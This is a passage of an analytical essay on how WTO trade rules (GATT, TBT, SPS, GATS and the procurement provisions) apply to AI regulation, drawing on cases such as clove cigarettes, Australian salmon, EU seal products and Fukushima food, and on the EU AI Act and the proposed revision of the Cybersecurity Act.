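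The United States said it exempted menthol because banning it might send millions of smokers into withdrawal, burdening the health care system, and might create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because menthol masks the harshness of tobacco just as clove does and so also defeats the purpose of the ban. And smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes, so it was unclear that either problem would arise. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, suggests that skepticism about the distinction between menthol and clove probably decided the case.

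The American worry that banning menthols would create a black market had some basis. Menthols had about a quarter of the market and cloves about a thousandth, and a ban on a popular product is harder to enforce. But accepting popularity as a reason for an exemption is dangerous, because domestic products are often the popular ones. A government could exempt a domestic AI assistant from safety rules by arguing that millions of people depend on it, while applying the rules to a foreign newcomer with few users.

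Neither side changed its law much. The two governments settled in 2014, and both the ban and the exemption survived.

*Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012) points out that the GATT's national treatment test, by contrast, has no step at which a government can justify harm to imports. A government must instead rely on the general exceptions, where it will face much the same question under the chapeau.

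### Exemptions that undo a real aim

In the best-known disputes about the chapeau, which forbids unjustifiable discrimination, tribunals accepted that the government had a real aim and that its measure was necessary, but ruled against the measure because of an exemption.

When Brazil banned imported retreaded tires, it exempted its partners in Mercosur, the South American customs union, because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against the ban. The WTO panel accepted the exemption because few tires were entering under it, but in 2007 the Appellate Body disagreed. The test is whether the reason for the discrimination relates to the measure's aim. The ban was meant to protect health, and mosquitoes breed in discarded tires whether or not the tires come from Mercosur countries. Brazil had a rational reason for the exemption, since it was complying with the tribunal's ruling, but that reason had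 nothing to do with health. Brazilian courts had also allowed domestic companies to import millions of used tires and retread them, which created the same waste.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with many online betting companies, challenged American laws against remote gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that these laws were necessary to protect public morals. But the United States lost because it could not show that the prohibition applied equally to foreign and domestic companies. Another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

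The panel had also faulted the United States because prosecutors had not prosecuted a few American betting companies. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning because a handful of cases means little without knowing how the authorities enforce the law overall. Similarly, an AI regulator's failure to pursue one domestic developer does not show favoritism. A written exemption for domestic developers would be much better evidence.

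The European Union's ban on seal products was harder to judge. The EU adopted it in 2009 because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunting cruel, but it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the exemption, while most of Canada's and Norway's did not. In 2014 the Appellate Body found three faults:

- The EU had not explained how the exemption fit its concern for seals, which can suffer just as much when an Inuk hunts them.
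- The criteria were loose enough to let in products from hunts that were really commercial.
- The EU had done less to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption than it had done for those in Greenland.

The EU made this exemption for a respectable reason, to protect the livelihood of people who have hunted seals for centuries. It was able to keep the exemption after amending the law in 2015 to require indigenous hunters to consider animal welfare. So a second aim can justify an exemption if the government limits how much the exemption undermines the first aim.

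Exemptions are just as common in AI policy. A government might bar foreign AI models from controlling its power grid because it fears sabotage, but exempt countries with which it has a trade agreement. It would then be in Brazil's position unless the agreement helped prevent sabotage, for instance by giving inspectors access to the developers' offices.

The chapeau cases are better evidence of inconsistency than of protectionism. The Mercosur exemption mainly helped tire makers in other countries, and the seal exemption mainly helped Greenland. Governments make exceptions for diplomatic and humanitarian reasons as well as commercial ones. An unexplained exemption is a good reason to ask who benefits, but the beneficiary may not be a domestic firm.

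### When conditions differ between countries

Unequal treatment is not always discrimination. The chapeau calls for a comparison only between countries where the same conditions prevail, and Article 2.3 of the SPS Agreement has a similar rule. A dispute about food from Japan shows that a case may depend heavily on what "conditions" means.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Korea restricted Japanese food. In 2013 it banned 28 kinds of fishery products from eight prefectures, and it required extra tests of other Japanese products in which inspectors found traces of cesium or iodine. Japan submitted measurements showing that its products were generally below Korea's own limit for radioactive cesium. In 2018 a panel concluded that conditions in Japan were similar to those elsewhere and that Korea was discriminating.

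The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2019 because the panel had relied on the radioactivity of the products without properly considering conditions where they came from. Those conditions, such as contamination of the environment around the damaged plant, could affect the products' *potential* for contamination. The Appellate Body did not decide whether conditions in Japan were different enough to justify the ban, but Korea could keep its restrictions.

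Officials who distrust an AI supplier because of its home government reason very similarly. Two models may get identical scores on every security test, while only one of the developers answers to a government that could order it to put a backdoor in the next update. By the Korean reasoning, the two suppliers could still pose different risks.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because scientists can sample the seabed near Fukushima but cannot measure a government's willingness to interfere with software. Countries also differ in so many ways that a government could always find some difference to justify excluding a rival's companies, so the difference has to make the stated danger more likely.

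Treating different countries identically can also be a fault. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American law on shrimp fishing, partly because officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same program for protecting sea turtles without asking whether it suited their conditions. A government makes a similar mistake if it accepts only its own method of safety testing when a foreign developer's method works as well.

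### Strict about one danger and relaxed about another

The comparison of risks comes from Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement. A complaining government must prove three things:

- The other government chose different levels of protection in comparable situations.
- The differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable.
- They result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

Canada succeeded with this claim in the Australian salmon case. Australia kept out salmon but admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for bait. All of these fish could bring in some of the same diseases, which was enough to make the situations comparable. The evidence suggested that the fish Australia admitted were at least as risky as the salmon. People usually eat salmon, whereas anglers put bait straight into water where other fish live, and aquarium owners sometimes release their pets.

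The tribunals then had to decide whether the inconsistency concealed a restriction on trade. They looked for what they called "warning signals", including the arbitrary difference itself, its size, and the lack of a proper risk assessment. They also pointed to the unexplained change between Australia's draft and final reports, and to Australia's lack of comparably strict controls on moving salmon within its own territory. They concluded that these signals together showed a concealed restriction, although none was conclusive alone.

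The United States and Canada made the same claim in the beef hormones case earlier that year, but it failed. They pointed out that Europe banned hormones as growth promoters but did not limit the same hormones occurring naturally in food such as eggs and milk. The Appellate Body thought this comparison absurd, because limiting natural hormones would have required a huge intervention in ordinary food production. Europe also let veterinarians give hormones to sick animals, but they did so rarely and under supervision.

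The complaining governments got further with a third comparison. Europe allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox and olaquindox, two antibacterial drugs that also promote growth, although carbadox was a suspected cause of cancer. The Appellate Body found this difference in treatment unjustifiable, but the claim failed because the governments had not shown that the difference led to discrimination or a disguised restriction. The panel had inferred that it did from the size of the difference, and from evidence that European farmers had used hormones less than North American ones and that officials hoped to reduce a surplus of beef. The Appellate Body gave more weight to evidence of genuine anxiety in Europe, including consumers' fear of cancer and scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs. The hormone ban also applied to European farmers.

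The two rulings are difficult to reconcile completely. Europe had no adequate risk assessment for its hormone ban either, yet the Appellate Body treated that failing as a sign of disguised protection only in Australia's case. The history seems to have made the difference. Europe could explain how its concern about hormones had developed, but nobody could explain why Australia had become so much more worried about salmon between drafts.

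The same comparison applies to AI. Suppose a government bars a foreign AI model because it might help someone build a pathogen, but lets domestic companies sell custom-made DNA without checking what customers order. Both could contribute to the same harm, and the DNA companies may contribute more than the model. A government that really feared an attack would probably want to act on both.

Governments can have innocent reasons for treating similar risks differently. They regulate dangers one at a time, usually after something goes wrong, and a new technology tends to attract more suspicion than an old one. Most countries could not defend all their safety rules as consistent. A difference in treatment becomes useful evidence of protectionism when the strict rule applies to imports and the lax one to domestic products, and officials cannot explain why even after someone has pointed it out.

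Governments can also remove an inconsistency by becoming stricter. After losing, Australia admitted some salmon but tightened its controls on other fish. The United States could have complied with the clove ruling by banning menthol cigarettes. If foreign AI developers complain that a government ignores a similar danger at home, the government may simply restrict their domestic rivals too. That would be fair, but it would not gain the foreign developers any customers.

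### Excluding suppliers by country

In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, proposed a rule that openly compares suppliers by country. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It concerns information and communications technology (ICT) in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health care. The rule would probably apply to a foreign AI model running in a hospital's or power company's systems, though it is not specifically about AI.

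The process would begin with a security risk assessment, or with another source such as a public statement blaming a country for a cyberattack. The Commission would then examine whether the country poses "serious and structural non-technical risks". Technical risks are flaws that engineers can find in a product. Non-technical ones come from whoever has power over the supplier. The Commission would consider, among other things:

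- whether the country's laws or practices make companies report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them
- whether it lacks courts and democratic controls that could correct such practices
- whether hackers controlled from the country have attacked others, and whether its government refuses to cooperate against them

Once the Commission designates a country, suppliers become "high-risk" if they are established there or controlled by the country, its companies or its nationals. They could no longer hold European cybersecurity certificates or help write cybersecurity standards. They would also lose access to public contracts and EU funding for technology in key systems. The Commission could forbid critical businesses to use these suppliers' components in those systems, and mobile network operators would have at most 36 months to remove them.

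The draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act names no country, but Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei* notes that China has long been the main suspect. A Chinese regulation in force since 2021 requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days.

#### China's complaint

According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, China told the WTO's services council in the first week of June that the EU's proposal was industrial protectionism in disguise. It argued that non-technical risk is an arbitrary standard that would exclude whole groups of companies because of where they come from. China said the proposal would break the EU's promises on market access, national treatment and equal treatment of foreign countries. It pointed to services that the EU had agreed to open, including data processing, software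 implementation and computer repair. It also relied on a GATS article that requires governments to administer their rules reasonably, objectively and impartially.

China wanted the EU to delete or substantially rewrite the provisions on countries, non-technical risks and high-risk suppliers. In July a Chinese trade promotion body suggested replacing them with technology-neutral rules focused on performance, according to *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

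#### The case for judging by jurisdiction

The Commission responds that performance tests miss the danger. A supplier's home government may engage in espionage, and a product that works well may contain a hidden "kill switch" that could shut down a phone network or power grid. Testers might not find the switch, and a supplier could also add one later in an update, so even a perfect test would only show that the product was safe on the day of the test.

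This argument is good, and probably stronger for AI than for telephone equipment. Nobody can read a large model's parameters the way an engineer reads source code, and developers replace their models frequently. The criteria also have some connection to the danger. A government that learns of unpatched vulnerabilities before anyone else could use them for attacks, and a company can hardly refuse to report them if no court would support its refusal.

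The proposal's criterion covers rules that make manufacturers report vulnerabilities to the authorities before attackers exploit them. It therefore applies to the Chinese rule but not to the EU's own Cyber Resilience Act, which requires reports only once attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. This distinction deserves the same scrutiny as the line Congress drew around menthol, but it has a sensible security reason that the menthol exemption lacked. A vulnerability that nobody has used yet is far more valuable to a spy than one that criminals are already exploiting.

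The closest WTO precedent is a 2016 dispute over tax havens, in which Panama challenged Argentina for applying harsher financial rules to suppliers from countries it considered uncooperative in sharing tax information. The panel presumed that suppliers from both groups of countries were alike because Argentina had sorted them by origin. The Appellate Body overturned this because the sorting also depended on whether Argentina could get tax information. A list of countries therefore does not by itself show that the suppliers on and off it are alike. The panel had also objected that Argentina counted as cooperative some countries that had only begun negotiating an agreement. The appeal left that finding without effect, but it is still sound guidance for anyone who keeps such a list. If the EU designated China and overlooked another country that met the same criteria, it would be hard to call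 the list even-handed.

#### Where the proposal fits the danger badly

The rule on nationals is the weakest part. It would treat a company in Lyon as high-risk if it were controlled by a Chinese citizen who had lived in France for thirty years. The Chinese government might pressure such a person through relatives in China, but that is a much less direct threat than a law that binds a company in Shenzhen.

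The proposal lets suppliers apply for an exemption. They must provide clear evidence of effective safeguards against interference by their home government, and the Commission has nine months to decide. This makes the rule more like a presumption than a ban, and partly answers China's complaint that the exclusion is automatic. But the exemption would cover only the use of components in key systems and related public contracts. An exempted supplier still could not hold a cybersecurity certificate, however well its products performed. Refusing to certify a product that the Commission has agreed to allow seems unlikely to make anyone safer.

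The Commission also has economic aims. It presents the revision as a way to ensure the EU's "security and strategic autonomy" and cites a report on European competitiveness. European equipment makers would gain from the exclusion of Chinese rivals, but so would Korean and American suppliers, which would be surprising if the rule were meant only to protect European firms.

#### From countries to companies

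Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that EU governments asked for the proposal to include a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers, and that several doubted the EU had the power to act, since national security is a matter for each member state. Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that by July many governments wanted more control over the designation of countries and suppliers.

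At the end of November they reportedly dropped the designation of countries altogether. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, cites a Politico report that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could ban or remove dangerous equipment. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, would still face restrictions, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The European Parliament must also agree to the revision before it becomes law, and at least one member, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands, has criticized the retreat.

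The governments retreated because they were threatened, so their retreat is not evidence that the original plan was protectionist. The new approach would make suppliers easier to compare, because the Commission would need evidence about each company and outsiders could ask whether others had behaved the same way. But if the danger lies in Chinese law, every company under that law poses it, including those that have never done anything wrong, and a company-by-company list would miss the next Chinese supplier. If the list contained only Chinese companies, China could also make nearly the same complaint again.

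### A threshold measured in computation

The EU's AI Act raises the opposite problem, since its wording is neutral but its heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on foreign firms. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, look for ways to misuse it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. (Whether trade agreements cover such duties at all is a separate question.)

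For most language models, training computation is approximately 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and be over it. The extra trillion tokens would probably not make the model much more dangerous, so the threshold, like Chile's steeply rising tax on spirits, can lead to very different treatment of similar products.

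The threshold's history is a little suspicious too. When European lawmakers settled on it in December 2023, outsiders believed only one or two American models exceeded it. France and Germany, which each had a promising young AI company, had pressed for lighter rules on such models.

But unlike Chile's tax, the threshold did not keep separating domestic models from foreign ones. Outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, which the French company Mistral released in July 2024, at about twice the threshold, and the EU did not raise the threshold to exempt it before the duties took effect in August 2025. Some strong foreign models were below the threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula above is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A government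 trying to protect Mistral would not have chosen a rule that covered Mistral but not one of its most serious competitors.

DeepSeek's example is more damaging to the threshold as a safety rule. If developers can build equally capable models with less computation, the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger. The Act partly corrects for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and by letting a developer above it argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. Under the reasoning in the clove case, these corrections would help the EU, because they let regulators respond to a model's danger when the threshold does not reflect it. How even-handed the rule is would depend on whether the Commission uses them as readily for European developers as for foreign ones.

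American critics think the effect on their companies is enough to show protectionism. In comments for the US government's 2026 report on trade barriers, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors free markets, argues that formally neutral European rules fall disproportionately on American firms. It objects that the AI Act bases fines on worldwide turnover and that the Act's fixed compliance costs keep smaller American firms out of the market.

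The clove ruling shows why the number of American firms affected by a rule cannot establish whether the rule is protectionist. American companies build most of the largest models, so almost any rule for large models will apply mainly to them, just as a safety rule for very large airliners would apply mainly to Boeing and Airbus. Where fines are based on turnover, a European company with the same worldwide sales as an American one would face the same maximum.

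A WTO precedent weighs against the point about fixed costs. The Dominican Republic required all cigarette companies to post a bond of the same size, and Honduras complained that the bond cost the importer of its cigarettes more per cigarette. The WTO Appellate Body, explaining the ruling on that complaint in the later clove case, said that the higher cost per cigarette did not conclusively show less favorable treatment, because it came from the importer's smaller sales and not from the rule itself. An unnecessary fixed cost could still be regulatory protectionism in Sykes's broader sense. In the European AI market, however, the leading American developers have far more customers than most European ones, so a fixed cost is often a lighter burden for the American companies.

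### Rules that favor leading developers

Trade law cannot address a common criticism of AI regulation, that safety rules protect large developers from small ones, whatever country they come from. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2023 that the US government license powerful AI models, some accused him of trying to keep out competitors who could not afford a license.

WTO law protects foreign suppliers, and only governments can bring complaints. If an American rule drives a small company in Ohio out of business and strengthens a large one in California, no WTO member has suffered discrimination. If the same rule drives out a French start-up, the start-up could ask its government to complain. But the complaint would have to show that the start-up was treated worse than American firms in general, and the Ohio company's failure would be evidence that the rule hurts small American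 firms too.

There is a reasonable case for extending the test. A pointless requirement is equally wasteful whether it falls on domestic or foreign firms, and customers lose choice either way. The method would also carry over easily, since one would ask whether the heavier burden on small developers follows from a greater danger, as the Appellate Body asked about clove and menthol cigarettes. And because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, even a modest extra barrier might give them lasting control of a technology that many other businesses depend on.

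The main objection is that foreign companies need protection that domestic ones do not. Foreigners cannot vote, and legislators have little reason to care whether foreign companies go bankrupt. A small domestic company can lobby its representatives, go to court or complain to a competition authority, and AI start-ups with wealthy investors have been fairly good at this.

Extending the test could also put nearly every safety rule in doubt, because most have some fixed cost. If a security evaluation costs $5 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends 25 percent. The start-up bears a much heavier burden, but its model may be just as dangerous. A small company can also release a model that anyone can download, and the consequences don't depend on the company's size. Exempting small companies would repeat the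 mistake of the menthol exemption, because people who wanted a dangerous model could get one from an exempt company.

Many AI laws also favor smaller developers. The EU's computation threshold spares developers who cannot afford the largest training runs. California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anyone applying the test consistently would also have to ask the leading developers' question of why a company's revenue should determine how dangerous its model is. There may be a good answer, such as that larger companies have more users and can better afford precautions, but it needs to be stated.

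Borrowing the question seems better than creating a new legal right. Before adopting a rule, legislators could ask whether small developers might reach the same level of safety more cheaply. A public laboratory that tested every model for a fee in proportion to the developer's revenue would remove most of the start-up's disadvantage without exempting its model from any requirement. If the leading developers supported the $5 million evaluation but opposed the laboratory, that would be some evidence that they wanted the rule to protect them from competition.

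## Which trade rules cover AI models and services

A government has to pass these tests only if a WTO agreement covers its AI measure. The GATT and the TBT Agreement cover goods, while GATS covers services. Negotiators had finished all three by 1994, when most software came on disks. No WTO tribunal has decided whether an AI model is a good or a service, and the answer probably depends on how the model reaches its users.

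### From cars to free downloads

Self-driving cars and hospital scanners that use AI to mark possible tumors are goods. If a country required every new car to recognize pedestrians in the dark, the rule would be a technical regulation under the Appellate Body's asbestos ruling, because it is mandatory, applies to an identifiable group of products and sets a characteristic they must have. The TBT Agreement would therefore apply.

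A government can't avoid the rules on goods by pointing out that cars and scanners also receive updates over the internet and send data to the manufacturer's servers, which looks more like a service. In the 1990s Canada taxed the advertising in Canadian editions of foreign magazines at 80 percent, and argued that the tax concerned advertising services. In 1997 the Appellate Body applied the GATT anyway, because magazines are goods, and held that obligations under the GATT and GATS can coexist. Ko (2026), in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act*, infers that the TBT Agreement would cover AI built into a physical product, but perhaps not the services that come with it.

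A chatbot used over the internet is a service, because no object crosses the border when someone in Brazil asks a question and a server in the United States sends the answer. Classifying that service is harder. Governments mostly used categories from the early 1990s to list the sectors they were opening, such as data processing, legal advice and education, and a chatbot can do all three. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds it unclear whether AI-powered services are variations on existing services or new ones.

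Tribunals have read old service categories broadly. In the gambling case, the United States had promised to open "other recreational services (except sporting)" and said it never meant to include betting, but the Appellate Body held that the promise covered betting. In 2009 it held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music sent over the internet, because the wording was general enough for its meaning to change over time. A promise on data processing therefore probably covers chatbots, although a government could still argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot's medical advice.

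A developer interface lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and use the answers. This is also a service, and it fits "data processing" better than a chatbot does, because the customer is buying computation to build another product. That product may be a good, such as a talking doll made in Vietnam that gets its replies from an American model. If a country banned dolls that connect to foreign models, Vietnam could challenge the ban under the TBT Agreement because the doll is a good, but the United States would probably have to rely on GATS because the model is supplied as a service.

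Neither the rules on goods nor the rules on services clearly cover model weights (a model's trained parameters) that anyone can download for free. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, borrows the term "e-products" for things that people can trade either physically or online, such as music. A hard drive containing a model's weights is a good when it passes through customs, but customs has nothing to inspect when someone downloads the same file. Governments disagree about such cases, and the EU favors the rules on services. Yet the EU based much of its AI Act on product safety law and, as Ko notes, notified the WTO of the draft as a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement, which covers goods.

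The lack of a price is probably not an obstacle, because GATS defines supplying a service to include distributing and delivering it, without mentioning payment. A more serious problem is that the developer may have no role after the download, when a local cloud company often runs the model and sells access. If a government bans the weights, that company loses customers, but the foreign developer may struggle to show that it was supplying any service in the country.

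### Why the classification matters

The TBT Agreement's necessity test applies to every technical regulation on goods, whether or not the government made a commitment on the product. Most of the useful obligations in GATS, however, apply only to sectors that a government has listed. Soprana gives the example of EU rules on AI that assesses students. Most EU countries fully opened secondary education to suppliers abroad, but Cyprus, Finland, Malta and Sweden made no commitment. The same rule might therefore violate Italy's GATS obligations but not Finland's.

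A country might make foreign developers wait nine months for a safety test while testing domestic products immediately. If the product is an AI scanner, the exporting country can rely on the TBT Agreement, which forbids this. If it is a chatbot in a sector that the importing country never listed, the delay would be lawful unless developers from another foreign country waited less.

In the sectors a country has listed, the GATS article on market access forbids only certain kinds of limits, including quotas on the number of suppliers. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote betting as a quota of zero. A ban on some type of AI service could therefore break a market access promise even if it applied equally to domestic firms.

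A rule about how to supply a service usually falls under a different article, on domestic regulation. Sekine thinks the AI Act's requirement of human oversight could count as a "technical standard" under this article, which has a kind of necessity test that says such standards should be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. But a complaining government must also show that the standard undermines a specific commitment, and that nobody could reasonably have expected the standard when the other government made the commitment. The first condition could be hard to meet, but the second should be easy for AI rules, since hardly anyone expected them in 1994.

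"Quality" is also an awkward standard for AI safety. A chatbot that gives clear, accurate instructions for making a pathogen is providing a high-quality service, but safety rules are meant to stop it. A tribunal would have to interpret the word broadly enough to include harm to other people, or find that almost any rule against misuse is more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality.

Negotiators intended to write fuller rules on domestic regulation later. In 2021 a group of 67 members, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed on some, but these mostly concern transparent and impartial licensing and contain no general necessity test.

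### When the government is the customer

Governments are exempt from most of these duties when they buy AI for their own use. The GATT's national treatment duty does not cover goods bought this way, and GATS exempts government purchases of services from the duties on market access, national treatment and equal treatment of foreign countries. The TBT Agreement does not cover the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases. A ministry can therefore refuse to buy any foreign chatbot for its staff, usually without having to justify the decision under trade law.

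The exemption does not cover purchases for commercial resale or for producing goods or services for commercial sale. The health minister who barred foreign models from public hospitals could probably rely on it if the hospitals treat patients free of charge. A public hospital that competes for paying patients would be a harder case. The exemption would mostly cover the European Commission's proposal to exclude high-risk suppliers from public contracts, but not the proposed power to forbid private phone companies from using those suppliers' equipment.

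Governments also face limits on using their contracts to control what contractors buy. The Canadian province of Ontario bought electricity from wind and solar farms only if they used a minimum share of local equipment. The Appellate Body ruled in 2013 that the procurement exemption did not apply, because Ontario was buying electricity but discriminating against foreign equipment. By the same reasoning, a government that hires an accounting firm might not be able to use the exemption to forbid the firm's accountants from using a foreign model. But the Ontario case concerned goods, and a tribunal might treat services differently.

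A separate WTO agreement on government procurement requires equal treatment, but only among the members that have joined it, and only for the agencies, purchases and contract sizes that each has listed. About 50 of the WTO's 166 members take part, including the United States, the EU countries and Japan, but not China.

This gap is large because governments are important customers for AI. It may also reduce disguised protectionism a little, because a government that wants to help a domestic developer can buy from it instead of inventing safety concerns about competitors' models.

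### What the EU's AI Act now requires

Most research on AI under WTO law concerns the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few practices and imposes heavy obligations on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. It also has rules on transparency and general-purpose models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties in July. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. For now, a foreign government's complaint would mostly concern the bans and the duties on transparency and general-purpose models.

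The amendments also added two bans, on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. According to the online guide *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, these apply from December 2, 2026 and bring the total number of bans to ten. A company may still sell a general image generator that has reasonable safeguards against such uses. That should help the EU if the new bans are challenged as unnecessary, because the law already uses the most obvious less restrictive alternative, a filter.

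### The bans

The original eight bans cover, among other practices, manipulating people without their awareness, exploiting vulnerable groups, "social scoring" that leads to unfair treatment, and reading employees' emotions. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) finds that the bans could conflict with both agreements by restricting market access and discriminating between like AI products or services.

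The market access problem is easier to see. If an EU country has opened a sector without conditions, a ban on one kind of AI service in that sector resembles the American ban on remote betting. Discrimination would be harder to prove, because a complaining government would have to show that the banned service competes with one that remains legal and that the ban favors European suppliers or those of a third country. If a foreign company's tool for rating tenants counted as social scoring while a European rival's did not, the comparison would resemble the one between clove and menthol cigarettes.

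The TBT Agreement may not cover all the bans. In the seal case, the Appellate Body overturned a finding that the EU's ban set a product characteristic. Its reason was that the ban depended on who had hunted the seal and why. Similarly, several of the AI bans depend on how a system is used. For example, an employer may not use software to detect whether staff are angry, but a doctor may use the same software for medical reasons. The new ban on sexual images fits the TBT Agreement better because it depends partly on a system's design and safeguards.

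If a ban did break a GATS duty, the EU could turn to the general exceptions. Soprana considers three of them:

- **Public morals or public order.** This could cover ethical dangers such as discrimination and bias. Many governments have published similar ethical principles for AI, which would make the defense more credible.
- **Life or health.** A government could use this exception for rules against AI that might injure people, for example by misdiagnosing them.
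- **Compliance with other laws.** The exception mentions laws on deception, privacy and safety. The ban would have to enforce specific obligations in those laws, which must themselves be consistent with GATS. It would not be enough for the ban to serve the same general goals.

The morals exception seems to fit the bans on social scoring and manipulation best. The panel in the gambling case accepted that public morals change over time, so the exception could cover moral views about AI that hardly anyone held when governments signed GATS. In *The Legality of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules*, Fang also concludes that the bans may conflict with GATS but that the exceptions could excuse them in some circumstances.

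The Act largely forbids police to use live face recognition to identify people in public places. Soprana thinks this ban falls outside GATS altogether because policing is a service that governments supply in the exercise of their authority. But companies sell the software commercially, so the exemption for government purchases may be a better reason for the same result.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

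Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Under the TBT Agreement, such procedures must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" in the product, given the risk if it falls short. A medical device may therefore need more testing than a toy. Ko, a South Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, sees three main ways the Act might go too far.

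The first is its treatment of updates. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", except for changes the provider planned and the original assessment covered. Some systems keep learning after their release, and their providers can't predict every change. If regulators interpret the requirement loosely, the original assessment may reveal little about the system people are using. If they demand a new assessment for every small update, they may break the TBT Agreement.

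Ko also doubts that developers can meet the Act's standard for training data, which must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The EU added that qualifier after its first draft, and the requirement is much easier to defend now that it doesn't demand perfection.

Finally, outside assessors are sometimes allowed to examine a trained model and its parameters, which many companies guard as trade secrets. Ko argues that this could conflict with the duty to protect confidential information, and that the parameters may not even show why the system made a decision. The Act allows this access only if other reasonable means of checking the system have failed, which weakens the objection.

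Ko concludes more broadly that the conflict comes from the WTO rules themselves, because they were written for physical products and one-time tests. This seems somewhat overstated. The TBT Agreement's clause on modified products would let regulators check what an update might have changed without repeating every test. Deciding what an update might have changed is difficult, but that is a technical problem that new trade rules would not solve.

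The Act's "conformity assessment" procedures are also lighter than they sound. Ko explains that providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products, and that only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The July amendments, which came after Ko's study, clarify that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. They also move industrial machinery from the Act's main system to the machinery safety law, to which the Commission must add similar AI requirements by August 2028.

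### Do WTO rules fit AI?

Sekine focuses on GATS and considers the necessity test the EU's biggest obstacle, because the Act can keep a system off the market entirely. Sekine still concludes that a tribunal could find the Act consistent with WTO law.

Sekine mainly objects that the rules rely too heavily on exceptions and "black-or-white thinking". A tribunal can declare a requirement lawful or unlawful, but it can't help two governments agree on a better one. Sekine would rather develop AI rules in newer trade and digital agreements between small groups of countries. Under the first of these to mention AI, between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, members need only "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI. Such agreements may make cooperation easier, but at present they would do much less than GATS to restrain a government using safety as a pretext.

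Soprana, Ko and Sekine agree that AI can fall under the rules on goods, the rules on services or both, and that the AI Act could conflict with these rules. They disagree about the main legal risk. Sekine worries most about necessity, Soprana expects governments to have trouble with the chapeau, and Ko is concerned with testing procedures, which matter mainly for goods. Ko wants to rethink the TBT Agreement, while Sekine looks for solutions outside the WTO. Soprana wants members to adapt the existing rules or clarify how they apply to AI, but admits that this is politically difficult.

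Clarification seems the most useful of these options for detecting protectionism. The tests for goods are already fairly demanding, and the uncertainty about chatbots and downloads is mostly about whether those tests apply. If members agreed that old commitments on data processing cover access to AI models, they would settle many of the arguable cases without writing a new test.

The table below shows the legal status of each test, assuming the government does not invoke national security. A test is "arguable" if it depends on what the government has listed or on an unsettled classification. Consistency here means treating suppliers equally. The SPS Agreement's duties to avoid arbitrary differences in how similar risks are treated and to base measures on a risk assessment are only analogies for AI in every case. Scientific evidence still matters for goods, however, as part of the necessity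 test.

| How the AI reaches its users | Purpose | Science | Necessity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car or medical device | Binding | Only an analogy | Binding | Binding |
| Through a chatbot or developer interface | Arguable | Only an analogy | Arguable | Binding between foreign countries; arguable between foreign and domestic suppliers |
| As weights downloaded free of charge | Arguable | Only an analogy | Arguable | Arguable |
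| Bought by a government for its own use, outside the procurement agreement | Only an analogy | Only an analogy | Only an analogy | Only an analogy |

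## When a government invokes national security

A government may be able to avoid most of these tests by invoking national security. The GATT and GATS each have a separate security exception, which is much looser than the general exceptions for morals and health.

### What the exceptions excuse

The disputed part of GATT Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action falls under one of three headings:

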